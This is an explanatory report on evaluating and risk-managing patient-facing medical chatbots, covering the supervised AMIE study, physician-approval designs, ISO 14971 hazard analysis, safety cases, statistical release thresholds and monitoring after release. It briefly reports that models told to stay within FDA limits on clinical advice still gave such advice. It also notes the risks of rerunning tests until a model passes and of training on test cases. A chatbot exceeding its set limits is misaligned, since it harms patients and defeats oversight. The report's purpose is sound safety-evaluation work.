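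A layperson would probably give a chatbot less information than these doctors did and be less able to notice what the answer left out. But a chatbot could ask a layperson for more details, while NOHARM scores a single reply. Its severe-harm rates therefore don't apply directly to the public, though its method could if doctors wrote cases from patients' own messages and rated the actions a patient can take, including answering another question.

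## What has happened when patients used these systems under supervision?

No patient acted on the advice in those tests. In the clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues, 100 people described a health problem to AMIE, Google's interviewing system, shortly before seeing a doctor about it. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. This is encouraging, but the clinic had screened out the patients in most danger, and the physician could correct AMIE's mistakes before anyone relied on them.

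### How the Boston study worked

The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary-care practice of about 40,000 patients, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Participants had an urgent-care appointment for a single problem, and the practice's staff had judged that they didn't need emergency care. Each patient went through five steps:

1. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient typed to AMIE from a computer. A physician watched the patient's screen over a video call, with their own camera and microphone off.
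2. AMIE took a history and presented possible diagnoses. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps to raise with the doctor.
3. The supervising physician talked to the patient straight after the chat, to answer questions and correct any errors.
4. The patient saw a different clinician, who was due to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand.
5. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records.

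The supervisors had to stop a chat if there was an immediate concern that someone would come to harm, if the chat caused serious distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. The clinical harm criterion was deliberately flexible, so its use depended largely on what each supervisor considered harmful. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused to check that the supervision was working, and they made no changes.

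Of the 114 people who began the chat, 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's rules, and five because the system failed. The other two were ineligible, one for a reason related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Both wanted to discuss a different problem from the one on their appointment record. They reached AMIE even though staff screened every patient, and a public chatbot has no such screening.

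The analysis covers the 98 people who also attended their appointment. One of the other two had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts, so the law didn't allow the planned video visit. Both saw their doctor later, and neither was harmed by missing the appointment. There was therefore little sign that AMIE's suggestions led people to skip care, though these patients had already booked a visit.

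### No stops, but some corrections

Supervisors spoke up three times without stopping the chat. Once, the supervisor asked whether the patient had symptoms of an emergency, and the patient did not. Another time, the supervisor clarified which changes should make the patient seek emergency care. The third time, the supervisor corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

The first two remarks concerned red flags and safety-netting, the parts of a consultation that matter most if the leading diagnosis is wrong. Neither remark counted as a safety stop, so "no safety stops" doesn't mean the physician had nothing to add. Because the supervisors spoke up, we can't tell from the study what those patients would have done without those remarks.

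These counts come from the March 2026 preprint. Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version in October. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement.

The two sets of numbers may be compatible. The made-up statement and the misplaced operation could be the same error. The preprint counts remarks that supervisors made during the chat or as it ended, so the higher figure might include additions made in the conversation afterwards. "As many as" also suggests some uncertainty about whether the same chat was counted twice. On this reading, supervisors added something to between 3% and 6% of chats, but confirming this would require the definitions behind the two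 counts.

*Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) is less favourable and mentions minor hallucinations and frequent additions by supervisors. "Frequent" is an exaggeration if there were at most six. But a rate of 3–6% would still matter in a product with millions of users, particularly if the additions were about when to go to hospital.

### How good were the diagnoses and plans?

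AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients (about 75%) and came first for 55 (56%).

AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the final diagnoses that the researchers used to mark it. Clinicians could read the suggestions before the visit, and for 52 patients no diagnostic test confirmed what the clinicians or a specialist concluded. Clinicians thought AMIE's material had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of the 44 visits for which they said they had read it. AMIE was somewhat less accurate for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. That would fit such an influence, but those cases may have been harder, and the difference was not statistically significant.

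AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers kept from both patients and clinicians. Eight physicians, three per case, compared these plans with the clinicians' own without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

The clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this is why AMIE proposed more diagnoses and less economical plans. For example, ordering a scan for stomach pain may seem more reasonable without an examination than after a doctor has pressed on the abdomen.

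The safety comparison also has weaknesses. With 98 patients, the absence of a significant difference doesn't establish that the plans were equally safe, and nobody followed AMIE's plans to see what would happen. The raters could often tell which plan was AMIE's. They guessed in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases). All eight raters also co-authored the study. This doesn't show that they favoured AMIE, but independent raters would give more convincing results.

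The Boston raters judged AMIE's coverage of past medical history inadequate in only two of 98 chats, family history in four, and medication history in one. In AIPatient Arena's simulated consultations, by contrast, models often left out past medical history. AMIE probably did better partly because its interview was structured and partly because each patient had one fairly contained problem instead of an intensive-care record.

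### What patients and doctors thought

Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat and stayed better after the appointment. But patients completed the first follow-up survey after talking with the supervising physician, so they may have been reacting partly to a doctor who had just answered their questions. Fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy.

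The physicians who rated the transcripts gave AMIE higher marks than patients did on all four questions that both groups answered, including those about empathy and whether it had understood the patient's concerns. As in Tan and colleagues' study of appointment preparation, clinicians' ratings were a poor substitute for asking patients. Patients' ratings are probably a poor substitute for asking clinicians, too.

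Clinicians found the material helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 visits where they had read it, and considered it somewhat harmful in one. In interviews, some compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. They said they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more checking them and discussing treatment.

In Schaekermann's study, clinicians described patients as better prepared and said they could build rapport faster. The title presents the study as evidence that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians, but the study had no control group, so it can't show whether the visits went better than they would have without AMIE.

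### Who and what the study left out

The most important gap is emergencies. No participant was sent to emergency care after the initial screening, and Brodeur and colleagues say that how well AMIE handles emergencies with real patients remains unstudied. The Boston results therefore can't offset ChatGPT Health's failure to send the patient with worsening asthma to hospital, because the Boston study included no comparable case for AMIE to handle.

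The study excluded people known to be pregnant because of the hospital's research rules, and people seeking mental health care because earlier simulations hadn't tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. Participants also had to speak English as a first language and already be patients of the practice. Someone who already has a doctor and an appointment is much safer using a chatbot than someone who has neither.

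Phone users couldn't take part either, because the supervisor needed to see the patient's screen on a laptop or desktop computer. Participants tended to be younger than the practice's usual urgent-care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe. An incomplete history may harm these patients most.

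All the participants knew that a physician was watching. This probably discouraged them from testing AMIE with invented symptoms or arguing with it about something they had read online, and it may have made them more patient with its questions. Being paid for the chat ($25, later raised to $50) could have had the same effect.

After 50 encounters, AMIE had become slow because it lacked computing capacity, so the researchers switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of quality. The overall results therefore combine two versions, each used with about 50 patients. Even 100 chats are too few to rule out a rare but serious harm.

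### Making a doctor approve the advice

In Boston, AMIE gave its suggestions to the patient, and the supervisor corrected them afterwards if necessary. In a stricter design, the system takes the patient's history, but a physician must approve any individual advice before the patient receives it.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compared a version of AMIE, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, with primary-care doctors and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants in simulated text consultations. All three had to question the patient but leave any individual diagnosis or treatment advice to an overseeing primary-care doctor, who reviewed the case later.

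The overseeing doctors strongly preferred g-AMIE's consultations to those of either human group, and g-AMIE followed the restriction accurately. The comparison may favor g-AMIE, because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinion. Clinicians trained to explain a diagnosis as they go could do worse under that rule than in an ordinary appointment.

The restriction also depends on clearly separating general information from individual advice, which is difficult. The reply that OpenAI approves for the dizzy user is worded generally, but the user would almost certainly take it as an explanation of their own symptoms.

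If the model didn't ask how quickly the headache came on, a live supervisor could ask the patient immediately. A physician reviewing the case later would have to notice that the answer was missing from an otherwise tidy summary, then contact the patient and wait for a reply. If the pain had started suddenly, that wait could be dangerous. An approval system must therefore let the model send people to hospital without permission, so its safety depends partly on the model's own triage.

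Reviewing a summary is also a poor way to catch omissions in general, which accounted for most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' NOHARM test. A reviewer can spot a dangerous drug in the summary, but has to think independently to realise that a necessary question or test is missing.

### Other supervised systems

Brodeur and colleagues describe several other patient-facing systems, which involve the clinician at different points in the process. The table compares them with the two versions of AMIE.

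| System | What it does | When a clinician or other person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | Takes a history and suggests diagnoses | During every chat and straight afterwards |
| g-AMIE | Takes a history in simulated consultations | Before the patient receives individual advice |
| Mo, from Alan Health | Answers patients' health questions | A physician rates every reply within 15 minutes |
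| Therabot | Provides mental-health support | People monitor every response and contact the patient if there is a problem |
| Hippocratic AI | Carries out low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis | A nurse takes over when the system hands the patient on |

According to Brodeur and colleagues, Mo and Therabot, like AMIE, needed few safety interventions. Real people used these systems, so the evidence is useful, and Therabot covers an area that AMIE's study excluded. The rates are hard to compare, though, because an intervention could mean stopping a conversation in one study and contacting the patient later in another.

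Timing also determines which harms supervision can prevent. A check within 15 minutes would be soon enough for most advice about a rash or a repeat prescription, but it could be too late for someone who has read that their chest pain is probably indigestion and has gone to bed. Hippocratic AI reduces this risk by keeping its system away from diagnosis entirely, so its record provides little evidence about the safety of chatbots that do diagnose.

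Babylon Health's older symptom checker operated autonomously, and critics raised concerns about misdiagnosis and harm to patients. Brodeur and colleagues contrast it with more recent virtual urgent care, in which clinicians review the transcripts and patients receive prescriptions only after a physician has reviewed the case.

### How much supervision catches, and what it costs

A low intervention rate can mean that the system made few mistakes or that the supervisors missed them. Researchers can't tell which without knowing how many mistakes there were. In the Boston study, physicians who later rated the transcripts found a few inadequate histories, and none of the three remarks in the preprint addressed those gaps. This wasn't necessarily a failure, because the supervisors' job was to prevent harm, not to complete the history, but a medicine missing from the history can also affect safety.

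Researchers could measure the catch rate by planting known errors in transcripts and counting how many the reviewing physicians found. They would need to include missing questions as well as false statements, and to hide the errors among many good transcripts, because a doctor who has approved the last 50 summaries without a problem may read the next one less carefully. The Boston supervisors warned about relying too heavily on AMIE and settling too early on the diagnoses it suggested.

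The second safeguard in Boston, the clinician who saw the patient, was less reliable than the first. Clinicians returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE wasn't connected to the practice's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians also complained that the material arrived outside their usual preparation time, which made them review the same patient twice.

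Live supervision increased total physician time. Each patient occupied one physician for the whole chat and the conversation afterwards, then had a normal appointment with another clinician. This makes sense in a first study, which aims to protect patients while finding out how the system behaves, but it would defeat the purpose of a service meant to relieve a shortage of doctors.

A chatbot that only prepares for the visit can shorten it. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI systems that question patients before a consultation, describes a trial of a chatbot called PreA at two centres in China. The trial randomised 2,138 people and analysed 2,069. PreA took a patient's history before a specialist visit and gave the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA without help from staff,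 compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA, a reduction of about 29%.

Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which was more time than it saved the doctor, but they didn't seem to mind. Patients and the people accompanying them rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 without PreA, and found the doctor more attentive. Because the trial was randomised, it is better evidence than the Boston interviews that a chatbot can improve the visit itself.

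The specialists also found PreA's reports more useful than the control reports, but those contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have been an improvement. More importantly, a shorter consultation is a benefit only if the doctor still catches what the chatbot missed. Doctors could have saved the 76 seconds by not needing to ask routine questions, or by accepting answers they would otherwise have checked. The results on time and communication can't show which.

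Doctors can't feasibly review every conversation on the largest public chatbots. Spending one minute on each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week would take five million hours a week, or about 125,000 doctors working 40 hours each. A company could instead send only the riskiest conversations to a doctor, but the model or another program would have to identify them. Conversations in which the system failed to recognise a danger to the patient would then be among the least likely to reach a doctor.

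## What must a safety assessment show before release?

Doctors can't review most conversations on a public chatbot, so its developer has to find the dangerous faults before release. Makers of medical software already have a method for this called clinical risk management. It works better for a product with one defined job, such as finding tumours on X-rays, than for a chatbot that answers questions about almost anything.

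### How makers of medical software manage risk

ISO (2019), the International Organization for Standardization, sets out the method in a standard called ISO 14971, which it confirmed as current in March 2025. A hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Luxardo, Tase and colleagues (2026), in *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices*, searched the guidance from regulators and standards bodies and found that only ISO 14971 described a structured process. In outline, the maker has to:

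1. State the intended use, including who will use the product, where and for what medical purpose, and how people might foreseeably misuse it.
2. List the hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone.
3. Estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm. If the likelihood is unknown, the maker records the possible consequences.
4. Compare each risk with a limit chosen in advance.
5. Add controls where a risk is too high, check that they work, and look for new hazards that they create.
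6. Judge whether the benefits outweigh the risk that remains.
7. Collect information after release, and go back to the earlier steps if it reveals a new hazard.

England's National Health Service has two standards for health software. DCB0129 is for manufacturers, who must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents. DCB0160 is for the hospitals, GP practices and other organisations that use the software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions (4.2 and 3.2) date from 2018. Focus groups for the review said the standards lacked rules on governing AI and needed stronger requirements for monitoring after release.

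The two NHS standards assume that an organisation other than the manufacturer deploys the product. A hospital that deploys a chatbot, for instance, can make sure that doctors have time to read its summaries. No organisation does this for a person who opens ChatGPT at home, so the developer would have to do the deploying organisation's job as well as its own.

For example, the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which covers referrals from the 111 line, rates each risk on five levels of likelihood, from "very low" to "very high", and five of severity, from "minor" to "catastrophic". Each risk gets a score from 1, which needs no further action, to 5, which is unacceptable. A score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical.

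If a chatbot never asks how fast a headache came on, the worst result is a death from a missed brain bleed. The NHS scale rates one patient's death as "major" and several deaths as "catastrophic". The same fault could affect everyone who sends a similar message, so "catastrophic" is the more cautious rating.

The likelihood scale is less helpful for a product this widely used. "Low" means that something could happen but won't on the great majority of occasions. If 1 in 1,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week had an emergency, and it missed 1% of those emergencies, the likelihood of a miss would count as "low", but 3,000 people a week would be affected. A developer therefore needs to estimate the number of people harmed as well as the rate.

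Manufacturers must also decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO requires them to set objective criteria for this but doesn't specify the levels. Luxardo and colleagues point out that the same risk can be more serious for some users than for others. A faulty insulin pump, for example, is more dangerous for someone newly diagnosed with poorly controlled diabetes than for an experienced patient. Both kinds of patient use public chatbots, which often can't distinguish between them.

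### Hazards of a chatbot that asks about symptoms

The table applies the method to a general chatbot that questions adults about new symptoms and advises them on what to do. The thresholds are invented. The developer should be 95% confident that the chatbot meets each one.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Control | Test | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag never asked about | The model answers the first message, or asks only about common conditions | Required questions for each main complaint before any advice to stay at home | Simulated patients who reveal a red flag only if asked | Omits the question in under 1% of these cases |
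| False reassurance | The model gives too much weight to a missing danger sign | An independent check on any advice to wait | Emergencies without the textbook signs | Advises waiting in under 1% of emergencies |
| Premature diagnosis | Training rewarded complete answers | A separate step that asks whether the evidence is sufficient | Cases that stop before the evidence supports a diagnosis | Presents a diagnosis as settled in under 5% of these cases |
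| Invented fact | The model fills a gap with something plausible | A comparison of the summary with the transcript, then confirmation by the user | Doctors check summaries against transcripts | An invention affects the advice in under 0.1% of conversations |
| User misreads the advice | A long reply lists several levels of care | One action at the top, with the reason for it | Lay users say what they would do next | At least 95% name the right action |
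| Crisis not recognised | The user hints at suicide, or gets worse during the chat | A check for signs of crisis after every message | Simulated patients whose condition changes | Offers crisis help in at least 99% of crises |

The limit for invented facts is ten times stricter than the limit for missed red flags, although an invention might do less harm than a missed emergency. The limits differ because they have different denominators: a model can invent a fact in any conversation, but it can miss a red flag only in the few people who have one.

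A model that told everyone to call an ambulance would meet the second threshold, so the developer also needs a limit on false alarms. For example, the model might be allowed to send no more than 10% of people with minor problems to an emergency department. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots that missed fewer psychiatric emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more often. Some models may therefore have to get better at distinguishing emergencies from less urgent cases, rather than just become more cautious, to meet both limits.

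Tests for the last row need patients who change during the conversation. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes simulated therapy patients whose internal states, such as hopelessness, rise or fall in response to the chatbot's replies. A developer could use such patients to check whether a model detects a crisis that was absent from the first message, and whether its replies made the patient worse.

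The list should also cover difficult and dishonest users. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) includes a classification of risky patient behaviour in text consultations, drawn from five patient-safety frameworks and refined with an expert panel. The behaviour ranges from accidentally leaving something out to inventing symptoms and trying to trick the system into giving an inappropriate prescription. For a chatbot that can't prescribe, accidental omissions probably matter most.

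Controls can create new hazards. Required red-flag questions make the conversation longer, which may lead more people to quit, and only 54% of people who began Symptomate's conversation finished it. Asking users to confirm a summary helps only if they read it. A crisis check could interrupt someone who mentions a relative's suicide while asking about grief.

A second model can check replies before the user sees them. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system in which small models handle triage and evaluation while a larger one writes the reply. Such a check could catch a reply that advises rest at home after the user has mentioned a stiff neck. If the chatbot never asked about a stiff neck, the second model would need instructions to look for missing questions as well as dangerous statements.

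### Turning the hazards into a safety case

A completed table doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial example for a coding agent, built from five kinds of element. They would look like this for the headache:

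- **Claim:** The chatbot sends adults with a dangerous new headache to emergency care.
- **Argument:** It asks about the red flags, recognises a dangerous answer, and gives advice that the user understands.
- **Warrant:** Simulated patients answer these questions much as real ones do.
- **Evidence:** The chatbot met its thresholds with simulated patients and lay users.
- **Defeater:** Real patients are often unsure when the pain began, and the simulated ones never were.

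The most useful part of the safety argument is the defeater, a fact that would undo the claim. Here, the defeater is that real patients may answer more vaguely than the simulated ones used in testing. Heerschap and colleagues tested their GPT-5.2 triage tool on a simulated patient that gave short, direct answers and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of them. A developer with similar test patients would have to add vaguer ones or withdraw the warrant.

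The argument also shows why passing each test separately isn't enough. Suppose the chatbot asks about the red flag in 98% of emergencies, gives the right advice in 99% of those, and 95% of the users who get that advice understand it. If 80% of those who understand it go to hospital, the overall share is:

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 74%

About a quarter of the emergencies would not reach hospital, even though the model made a mistake in only 3% of them. Assuming that 80% of patients follow the advice is optimistic, since fewer than a quarter of Symptomate's conversation users planned to follow advice to go to an emergency department.

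*Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model error, which is a false or misleading answer, from a pathway error, in which the exchange leads to an unsafe action or delay. A correct answer can cause a pathway error if the patient takes it as a reason not to call the clinic, while a patient who asks a nurse about a wrong answer first may avoid one. Developers choose the wording, length and order of the advice, which all affect what users do, though it would be unfair to blame developers for every ignored warning.

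The coding-agent example was written for a decision on whether to fund more work. Its claim was that a full case for deployment would be possible once the controls and evidence were in place. A chatbot developer could write a similar interim case before each new stage of testing, for example to justify moving from simulated patients to supervised testing with real ones.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence. Empirical evidence comes from tests and user studies, comparative evidence from benchmarking, model-based evidence from quantitative risk analysis, and mechanistic evidence from explanations of why a model behaves as it does. Almost all the evidence on medical chatbots is empirical or comparative. Without a reliable explanation of how a model decides that a symptom is urgent, its developer has to test a great many cases.

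### How many clean cases are enough?

If a chatbot's true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n emergencies without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of consultations are emergencies.

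| Emergencies with no miss | The true miss rate could still be | Consultations needed to see that many emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

The same formula applies to any kind of harm. Supervisors stopped none of the 100 AMIE chats in Boston, so the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3%. The result sets no upper limit on the rate of missed emergencies, because the clinic had screened out patients with emergencies and n was therefore zero.

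When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For example, if follow-up would find only half of the missed emergencies, the upper limit on the miss rate doubles, and the developer needs 600 emergencies with no detected miss to show a rate below 1%.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for other levels. At 99%, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.6, so showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 460 emergencies with no failures. A developer might reasonably use 99% for deaths and 95% for a misread instruction.

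Demanding a perfect record also fails many good systems. A chatbot that misses 1 emergency in 500 is well below a 1% limit, but it has only a 55% chance of catching all of 300 emergencies. A developer could be tempted to repeat the test until the chatbot passed. A larger test can allow a few misses. If a chatbot misses no more than four of 1,000 emergencies, its true miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, and a chatbot that misses 1 in 500 would pass this test about 95% of the time. The developer has to choose the number of cases and the permitted misses before testing.

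The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so repeated runs of one case don't count as new cases. Running 15 emergencies 20 times each produces 300 answers, but if the model responds to each case the same way every time, those answers provide only about as much evidence as 15. Even if the model misses none of the 15 emergencies, its true miss rate could still be 18%.

A tool can also perform acceptably on average but be dangerous for some patients. Heerschap and colleagues' GPT-5.2 tool under-triaged 26.3% of visits for acute neurological complaints, a group that includes strokes. That was about twice its overall rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If a tool missed none of 300 emergencies, but only 30 of them involved pregnant women, its miss rate for pregnant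 women could still be 10%. Showing a rate below 1% for each of ten groups would take about 3,000 emergencies with no misses.

Written cases make these numbers practical because every case can be an emergency. The limit then applies only to emergencies like those in the test, and a developer could get a better result by choosing easier cases. It is safer to draw the cases at random from real emergency records and have outside doctors control the selection.

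### Building up the evidence

Different kinds of study provide evidence for different parts of the safety case. The table orders them so that real patients use a chatbot only after cheaper tests have found its more obvious faults.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | Whether the advice is right when the model has the facts | Whether the model would have obtained those facts |
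| Simulated patients | Whether the model asks about hidden dangers and stops at a sensible point | How real people describe their symptoms or react to the questions |
| Lay users | Whether people answer, finish the conversation and understand the advice | What they would do when ill and frightened |
| Supervised patients | Whether the system works with people who are ill, while a doctor can step in | What happens without the doctor, and how often rare harms occur |
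| Controlled trial | Whether access to the chatbot changes the care people get, or their health | Very rare harms, and the effects of later versions |
| Monitoring | Which harms and uses appear in a much larger population | Whether the chatbot caused a harm, unless there is a suitable comparison |

Published research has concentrated on the first row. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed 286 articles and found that 184 assessed the quality of chatbots' outputs. Only ten concerned symptom assessment and self-care.

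Vignettes are still the right place to start. A developer can run thousands in a day, and a model that reads the full history of a patient having a heart attack and sends them home shouldn't reach real patients. Requiring a single-letter answer can raise or lower the miss rate, so a good first stage would let the model reply freely and have doctors score what a patient would do after reading the answer.

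Heerschap and colleagues recommend large automated tests early on and, closer to release, tests with simulated patients, scoring by another model, and review by doctors. They had clinicians and GPT-5.2 score the same triage consultations, and the average correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the model could also see reference answers written by clinicians, it agreed with the clinicians much more about whether the triage advice was appropriate. Automated scoring can therefore help find problems, but a developer shouldn't use it alone to decide that a chatbot is ready for patients.

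The lay users in the third stage should resemble the people who will use the product. Heerschap and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to rate how well their tools communicated, and the students' ratings had almost no relationship to the clinicians'. Young, healthy students are also unlikely to share the difficulties of an 80-year-old who has several illnesses and types slowly. People can safely act out an emergency at this stage, so the developer can learn whether they mention the dangerous symptom and can say where to go.

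The next step is a study with supervised patients. A study of a few hundred people can find common problems, such as a confusing question or a system that keeps failing. But it can't put a useful upper limit on the rate of missed emergencies unless it includes many emergencies. Researchers could test the chatbot in an emergency department on patients whom a nurse has already assessed, and compare its advice with the doctors' conclusions without delaying anyone's treatment. However, people who have already decided to go to hospital may describe their symptoms differently from those who haven't.

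A controlled trial compares the chatbot with whatever people would otherwise use, which could be a search engine, a phone line, a symptom checker or nothing. This comparison is needed to justify the remaining risk. A chatbot that misses 2% of emergencies would endanger people who would otherwise have called a nurse who misses 1%, but it would help people who would otherwise have waited until morning. Measuring serious harm could take tens of thousands of people in each group, so most trials would have to measure something more common, such as how long people with urgent problems took to reach care.

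General-purpose chatbots haven't followed this order. Hundreds of millions of people already ask them about health, while most of the evidence still comes from written cases and simulations. For these products, "before release" means before the next version, or before a new feature such as access to medical records. Trials are easier to run at this stage because researchers can randomly give some users the new version and others the old one. But the old version may never have passed a proper assessment, so it is a poor standard for safety.

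### When an update requires new tests

Good safety results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. OpenAI replaced a model less than two months after advertising it for its health skills, which is less time than most trials take. The version of AMIE changed during the Boston study. Heerschap and colleagues had to use a newer model for some of their simulations because GPT-4o was no longer available.

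Repeating every stage after every change would stop developers from fixing dangerous faults quickly. Testing nothing would be worse, because even a small change can matter, as Hua and colleagues' short instruction did for Gemini Flash Lite. The amount of retesting could depend on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, further training or new instructions | All emergency vignettes and simulated patients, including the limit on false alarms |
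| New layout, reply length or style of questioning | The same tests, plus lay users |
| New users or abilities, such as advising on pregnancy or renewing prescriptions | The hazard list, then every stage that the new hazards affect |
| A repair after a serious incident | Cases like the incident, plus the full emergency set |

In the first two situations, the developer should give the old and new versions the same cases. The average score could stay the same even if an update fixes ten headache cases and breaks ten chest-pain cases, so doctors should look at every emergency that the old version handled correctly and the new one missed. Some of the cases also need to stay secret and change over time, or the developer may end up training the model on them.

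Regulators have begun to allow for software that changes often. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that under European and British rules, developers are expected to assess and validate each update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also authorise a limited range of updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. For a chatbot, such a plan might permit new wording for red-flag questions, provided the new version meets the same thresholds. A completely new model would be harder to fit into such a plan, since nobody could say beforehand how its behaviour would differ.

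### Monitoring after release

Some harms will appear only after millions of conversations. Inviting complaints is the simplest way to look for them and can reveal new hazards, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a hazard is, because the people harmed most may never complain. A user who wrongly stays at home may die, and one who recovers may not realise that the advice was dangerous. Drug regulators have a similar problem, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using the number of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

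To measure how often a chatbot misses emergencies, a developer needs a random sample of conversations and some way to find out what happened to the users afterward. Users could agree in advance to receive a message two days later, or to have their conversations linked to their hospital records. If 1% of conversations are emergencies, a sample of 3,000 contains only about 30, which can't rule out a miss rate of 10%. The developer could add more conversations about chest pain, sudden headaches and other dangerous complaints, then weight the results to match ordinary use. It would still need the random sample, because some emergencies begin with a complaint that no filter would select.

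Sidiropoulou and colleagues suggest looking for three properties when a chatbot exchange has affected a patient's care. Traceability means a clinician can reconstruct what the patient understood, which facts the chatbot lacked and what the patient did. Reversibility means the patient can still correct the decision in time. Returnability means the patient can reach a named professional or service with the responsibility and capacity to help. These are ideas to test, not validated measures.

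Returnability is the most useful of the three for checking referrals. Almost every model tells patients to see a professional, but monitoring should count how many of those who needed to see one did. Someone who follows the advice to call a GP may still go two weeks without care because no earlier appointment is available. A chatbot can't create appointments, but it could ask whether the person got one and suggest another route if not.

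Before release, the developer should also decide which monitoring findings would make it restrict or withdraw the symptom advice, and who has the authority to do so. One avoidable death might call for an investigation within hours, while a slow rise in false alarms could wait for the next update. If the developer waits until the product is popular to decide these things, the people responsible for growth may end up deciding how much harm is acceptable.

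### A product with no fixed intended use

Risk management begins with a product's intended use, and a general chatbot doesn't have one in the usual sense. OpenAI says its health feature is not for diagnosis or treatment. Taken literally, this disclaimer would mean that a missed brain bleed resulted from misuse of the chatbot. *Emerging shadow health systems* argues that manufacturers can use such disclaimers to keep a chatbot outside European medical device law, whose scope depends on what the maker intends.

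Even if using a chatbot for diagnosis counts as misuse, the assessment should cover the hazard. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to document reasonably foreseeable misuse. In a Pew survey, a quarter of American adults said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, so developers can hardly call this use unforeseeable.

Instructing a chatbot to stay within a narrow use may not work either. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to stay within the FDA's limits on clinical advice. Both still readily gave the kind of advice that would make them medical devices. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a developer who relies on an instruction to limit use has to test it like any other control.

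Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that the wording of a question can change how a model is used after its risk assessment has finished, even if the model was adapted for medicine. They imagine a tool that helps GPs look for lung cancer on X-rays. One doctor asks it to check for cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The second request turns it into a tool for lung disease in general, a use its maker never assessed.

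Invented facts are also hard to assess with the usual method. If the maker can't estimate how often they will cause harm, it has to rate them by severity alone. Assuming the worst case could make the whole product look unacceptable, while a low rating could hide a serious danger. Onitiu and colleagues add that training a model to avoid some of these errors doesn't remove the others and may introduce new ones.

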